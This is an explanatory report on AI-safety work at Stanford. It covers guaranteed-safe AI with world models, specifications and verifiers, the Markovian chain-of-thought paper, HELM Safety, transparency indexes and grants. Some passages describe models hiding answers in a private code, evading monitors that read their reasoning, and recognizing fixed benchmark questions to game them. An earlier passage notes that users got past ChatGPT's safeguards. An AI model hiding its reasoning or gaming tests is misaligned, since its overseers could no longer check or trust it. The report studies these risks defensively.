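Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that testing is not enough for the most capable systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Kochenderfer uses bridges to argue for starting small. The two arguments are compatible, but theory matters more if the first failure could be unrecoverable.

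The **guaranteed safe AI** proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces a quantitative guarantee. The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never violates its specification. A weaker one is a proof that the probability of a violation is below some limit. An even weaker one is an estimate of that limit that is certain to become accurate only with enough computing time.

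A safety proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a plan that is provably safe according to the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. With ε at one in 10,000, this minimum is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, then checking it again or shutting it down.

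Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted but rejects its main claims. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. The largest network in the 2026 competition was much smaller than that, which supports this argument.

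Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, mostly agrees about large models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), but says that the guarantees do not depend on reasoning about their parameters. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, explains the alternative in a comment on Ammann's post. The AI can reach its answer by any method, but it must supply a proof that the answer meets the specification. A simple program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof before the answer can take effect. This avoids the problem of deceptive alignment, at least for harms that the specification covers, because the check does not depend on what the AI intends.

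Hatfield-Dodds also objects that this only moves the difficulty into the world model, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. For a machine that makes DNA, proving a sequence harmless to people would require far more biology than anyone knows. Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that the physical sciences lack the complete rules needed for such proofs. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars came with a guarantee against certain bugs, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed.

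Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Similarly, scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins would let it enter a human cell, without simulating a human body. They would reject the virus if they were unsure, but the same rule would block some useful gene therapies.

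The reply also narrows the proposal considerably. Ammann considers it promising for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Commenting under the same post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but near-future AI in general to argue that it is necessary. The criticism is fair because a verified power grid, though valuable even in a world with dangerous AI, would not make a general-purpose assistant safe.

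Hatfield-Dodds also says that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if people believed the guarantee. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the world model's assumptions do, and engineers monitor the system to find out when those assumptions fail. Seshia and colleagues recommended such monitoring in 2017.

Progress in AI has strengthened one part of the proposal. In early 2025 Ammann cited a benchmark of formal mathematics problems on which AI scores had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By late 2026 AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics, so a shortage of people who can write proofs is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, and expected modeling and specification to be the hardest parts. For example, a proof checker will accept a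 valid proof about a virus even if the underlying model leaves out one of the ways the virus can enter a cell.

Ammann expects AI to help there too, by drafting models and finding counterexamples for human experts to review. Hatfield-Dodds calls the program "vaporware" but would welcome a demonstration. A demonstration would be convincing if it involved a physical system that people interact with, provided a guarantee strong enough to be useful, and held up when outsiders tried to break it.

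## Shared work, funding and the Center's place at Stanford

Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, is the Center's closest link to alignment research. The remark about existential risk in the Future of Life Institute profile is better evidence of Barrett's own views than of the Center's program, because the Center's mission statement and list of research areas do not mention existential risk.

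Barrett has also received money for alignment research. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, recommended a grant of $153,820 for Barrett and Scott Viteri, a doctoral student at the Center. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar* lists an earlier grant of $6,500, awarded in January 2020 to cover visiting experts' travel for a seminar on AI safety led by Dorsa Sadigh. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

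### Making a model's reasoning matter

Barrett and Viteri's best-documented joint work is about chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. People could check this text for mistakes or bad intentions, but that only helps if the answer depends on it. Earlier experiments had found that it often does not. Researchers could alter the reasoning without changing the answer, and the written reasoning left out features of the prompt that had influenced the answer.

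Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, take away the model's way around its own reasoning. The model reads a question and writes a chain of thought of limited length, such as 100 tokens for a grade-school math problem. It then has to predict the answer from that text alone, without seeing the question again. ("Markovian" describes a process in which the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the written reasoning.)

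The reward for each chain of thought is

R = ln P(correct answer | new reasoning) − ln P′(correct answer | original reasoning)

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to the correct answer. P′ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the original model, which works from its own reasoning. If P′ is 0.2 and P is 0.6, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The model writes several chains of thought for each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Training also makes the model better at getting the answer from the reasoning.

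A model could cheat by hiding the answer in a private code, such as odd word choices. Training therefore penalizes text that the original model would have been unlikely to produce.

The researchers used small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Across five sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 19% to 67%. A comparison model that could still see the question reached 70%, so hiding it reduced accuracy only slightly on average, though the gap was 13 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The improvement is less impressive because the starting point was so low. On MMLU, where questions have four options, the untrained model scored 21%, which is worse than guessing. Some of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form.

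Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters. On one set of science questions, their model lost 25 points more accuracy than the comparison model. The average difference across the five sets was 9 points. The experimental design made such a difference likely, because their model could not see the question and had only the reasoning to rely on. Better evidence is that the reasoning also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is probably too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message.

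The method ensures that the reasoning contains enough information to produce the answer, but not that it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. The model could still work out the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterwards, which the researchers consider unlikely but do not rule out. They have not yet tested how well people understand the reasoning.

The paper is framed as work on interpretability, the study of why models behave as they do. It matters for alignment because developers already check models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, such as text about whether the model will be caught. These checks are a much better safeguard if a model cannot act on a plan without writing it down. But the experiments used questions with known answers, so they do not show whether a model with a harmful goal would reveal it.

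The approach also differs from most of the Center's work, which involves proving that a system meets a specification or estimating how often it fails. Viteri and colleagues instead change how the system works so that people have a better chance of checking it.

Viteri and colleagues presented the paper in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Three of its four authors appear on the Center's people page, and the acknowledgments list support from the Center. The acknowledgments do not list the grant to Barrett and Viteri, so it is unclear whether that money paid for any of this research. They do list a separate Coefficient Giving grant to Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral scholar at the Center.

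### Students, sponsors and speakers

Alignment is a small part of the Center's research. Two graduate students, including Viteri, list it as their topic on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's people page. These labels are a crude measure, since Lamparth's topic, "interpretability, robustness and safety of language models," fits the Markovian paper but doesn't mention alignment. Lamparth teaches Stanford's introductory course on AI safety.

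The Stanford Center for AI Safety's 2026 overview names 11 sponsors, most of them industrial companies or government agencies:

- **Members:** Torc Robotics, Accenture and NRI
- **Federal sponsors:** DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation
- **Additional sponsors:** Ford, Siemens, GE Global Research, IBM, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy

Only the last two are known mainly for their concern about catastrophic risks. The overview does not list each sponsor's contribution, but the grant to Barrett and Viteri was about what a company pays for a year of mid-level membership. Companies may also have more say over the research than the funder of a single grant would. According to the overview, members at the highest level have a chance to define flagship projects with faculty. Members can ask that any extra money they give go to a particular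 subject or professor, although the program director decides how to allocate it.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety's annual meeting in October 2026 gave much more time to language models than the list of students would suggest. Besides the speakers from Anthropic and Cohere, the Center invited Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, to talk about evaluating AI companions. Hamed Hassani, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who also works at Google, was to discuss attacks spread across several AI agents. Sydney Katz and Robert Moss, two former students who founded a company that estimates the risks of autonomous systems for insurers, were to discuss continuous monitoring.

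Little of this was alignment research in the narrow sense. Dave Orr of Anthropic previously directed engineering for safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, but now leads work to prevent misuse. Orr's announced topics included classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, access controls, and monitoring. The program came closest to alignment in the student talk on using adaptive stress testing to make language models less deceptive. On this evidence, the Center has moved toward language models faster than toward alignment.

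### The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

The Center has closer ties to people who study catastrophe in general. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of "Preventing Human Extinction," an undergraduate course taught by Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, a historian of information and technology. According to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors from about 2021, the two became co-directors when SERI began in 2020. SERI belongs to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and covers pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change as well as AI.

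SERI's early work was mostly education, including summer research fellowships, conferences and student reading groups, one of them on AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million over two years for this work in January 2021 and later added $630,000 for general support. Founders Pledge warned that the results would be hard to measure, because a student who becomes interested in existential risks may need many years to do anything about them.

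Luby and Edwards are both affiliated faculty at the Center, and the Center's overview lists the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) as an affiliated organization. Emma Beharry, one of the Center's two alignment students, has a page on SERI's website. The Center, SERI and CISAC all supported Lamparth during the first phase of the Markovian project.

SERI remains active. Stuart Russell, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, gave the opening talk at its one-day symposium in April 2026. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* also lists sessions on AI and geopolitics, the effects of AI on society, biodefense and nuclear weapons. Luby spoke, as did Rob Reich, a political theorist affiliated with both the Center and HAI. None of the Center's three directors was on the program. The sessions were mainly about policy, so SERI connects the Center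 to people who fear catastrophe, but only weakly to technical alignment research.

### HAI

Stanford HAI is much larger than either organization. In May 2026 the university announced that it was merging HAI with Stanford Data Science under the HAI name, with the computer scientist James Landay as leader. Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* describes a network of more than 400 scholars, which had already given out $60 million in research grants. The combined institute's three priorities are using AI and data science for discovery, improving education, and studying and shaping AI's effects on society. Safety is not a separate priority, though it could come under the third.

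Stanford HAI lists the Center as a research partner, a category separate from the institute's own centers and labs. Other partners include Stanford's RegLab, which works on technology for government. The Center has a more substantial connection to HAI through Mykel Kochenderfer and Reich, who are both senior fellows there.

HAI also defines AI safety broadly enough to include alignment. Its glossary entry covers accidents, misuse, and loss of human control, which it explains as "systems pursuing goals in unsafe ways," and says that AI should be "aligned with human intentions and societal values." This is close to the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. However, the entry does not commit anyone to research, and most of HAI's technical work on language models has come from a different center.

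### The Center for Research on Foundation Models

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) is one of the institute's own centers, according to Stanford HAI's *Centers & Labs*. The computer scientist Percy Liang directs it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) announced CRFM as a group of more than 175 researchers who would study how foundation models work and affect society. A few companies controlled the computing power and data needed to build such models, and CRFM wanted outsiders to be able to examine and criticize them. More than 100 Stanford scholars wrote its first report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which has a section on AI safety and alignment.

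CRFM is best known for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a system for giving many models the same tests and publishing the results. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five sets of safety tests and reports results for 24 models. The tests cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

*Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) uses the scores to compare AI companies. In November 2025, GPT-5 had the highest average of the models compared, at 0.98 out of 1, and Grok-4 had the lowest, at 0.84. Grok-4 scored only 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests models with direct requests for help with things like cybercrime or chemical weapons, but its scores of at least 0.92 on the other four tests raised its average. An engineer looking for dangerous failures would care much more about the HarmBench score than the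 average.

Even a high HarmBench score has limited meaning. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from a Stanford lab that catalogs AI tests, explains that HELM makes each harmful request directly. The original test also disguised the requests with 16 attack methods. AIMS now marks the test as saturated, which means the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

*HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) added a comparison of models on seven Arabic-language tests to HELM, but the software is now in maintenance mode. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, new versions have no fixed schedule, and the maintainers no longer have time to actively support research collaborations.

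CRFM's other major project rates companies instead of models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators to measure how much developers disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This overstates the decline, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter. They also added four companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Still, the scores of some companies already in the index fell sharply. Meta's dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

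The index is useful for safety because outsiders need information to check a company's claims. Companies usually publish some results from tests of their models' abilities and risks, but they are less open about their methods and about whether test questions appeared in the training data. Few of their results are easy for others to reproduce.

### Two kinds of evidence, and one funder

CRFM's HELM benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts, which makes it easy to compare companies. The Center's researchers instead want to know how often a particular system will fail in use. A HELM score cannot measure this, because nobody chose the prompts to match what users type. A fixed public test may also be especially vulnerable to deceptive alignment, since a model could learn to recognize the questions.

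Open Philanthropy has supported researchers at both centers, but very unevenly. The amounts below come from its grant pages and from Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* and *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
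| Liang | Safety and alignment research | 2017 | $1,337,600 |
| Liang | Safety and alignment research | 2021 | $1,500,000 |
| Liang | An engineer for HELM | 2023 | $250,000 |
| Liang | A test of AI agents' hacking ability | 2024 | $2,937,000 |
| SERI | Student education | 2021 | $1,500,000 |
| SERI | General support | After January 2021 | $630,000 |
| Barrett and Viteri | Alignment research | Not stated | $153,820 |
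| Sadigh | Travel for seminar speakers | 2020 | $6,500 |

Liang's four grants total about $6 million, nearly 40 times the total for the Center's three researchers. The two grants for safety and alignment research make up almost half of the $6 million.

Much of Liang's first grant was for engineering. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists four possible topics: resisting adversarial attacks, verifying the implementation of machine-learning systems, getting models to recognize their own uncertainty, and using ordinary language to specify goals. The first two are similar to topics in the Center's brochure. Liang argued that experiments could show whether research on these topics was making progress, and that its principles would probably also help with catastrophic risks, though this would be much harder to check.

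Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with Liang about which problems were most important. They attributed this to different intuitions and chose not to settle on a fixed agenda. The program officer, Daniel Dewey, had initially been skeptical of one of Liang's ideas but had already changed his mind. So Open Philanthropy, which was worried about catastrophe, was willing to pay for work on robustness and verification, provided that the researcher shared its concerns.

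Despite their overlapping subject matter, the Center and CRFM have no obvious partnership. The Center's overview lists HAI and SERI as affiliated organizations but not CRFM, and neither the overview nor HAI's lists of labs and partners mentions a joint project between the two centers. They could help each other, since CRFM has collected answers from dozens of models to the same harmful requests, and the Center has methods for estimating how often a failure will occur under realistic conditions.
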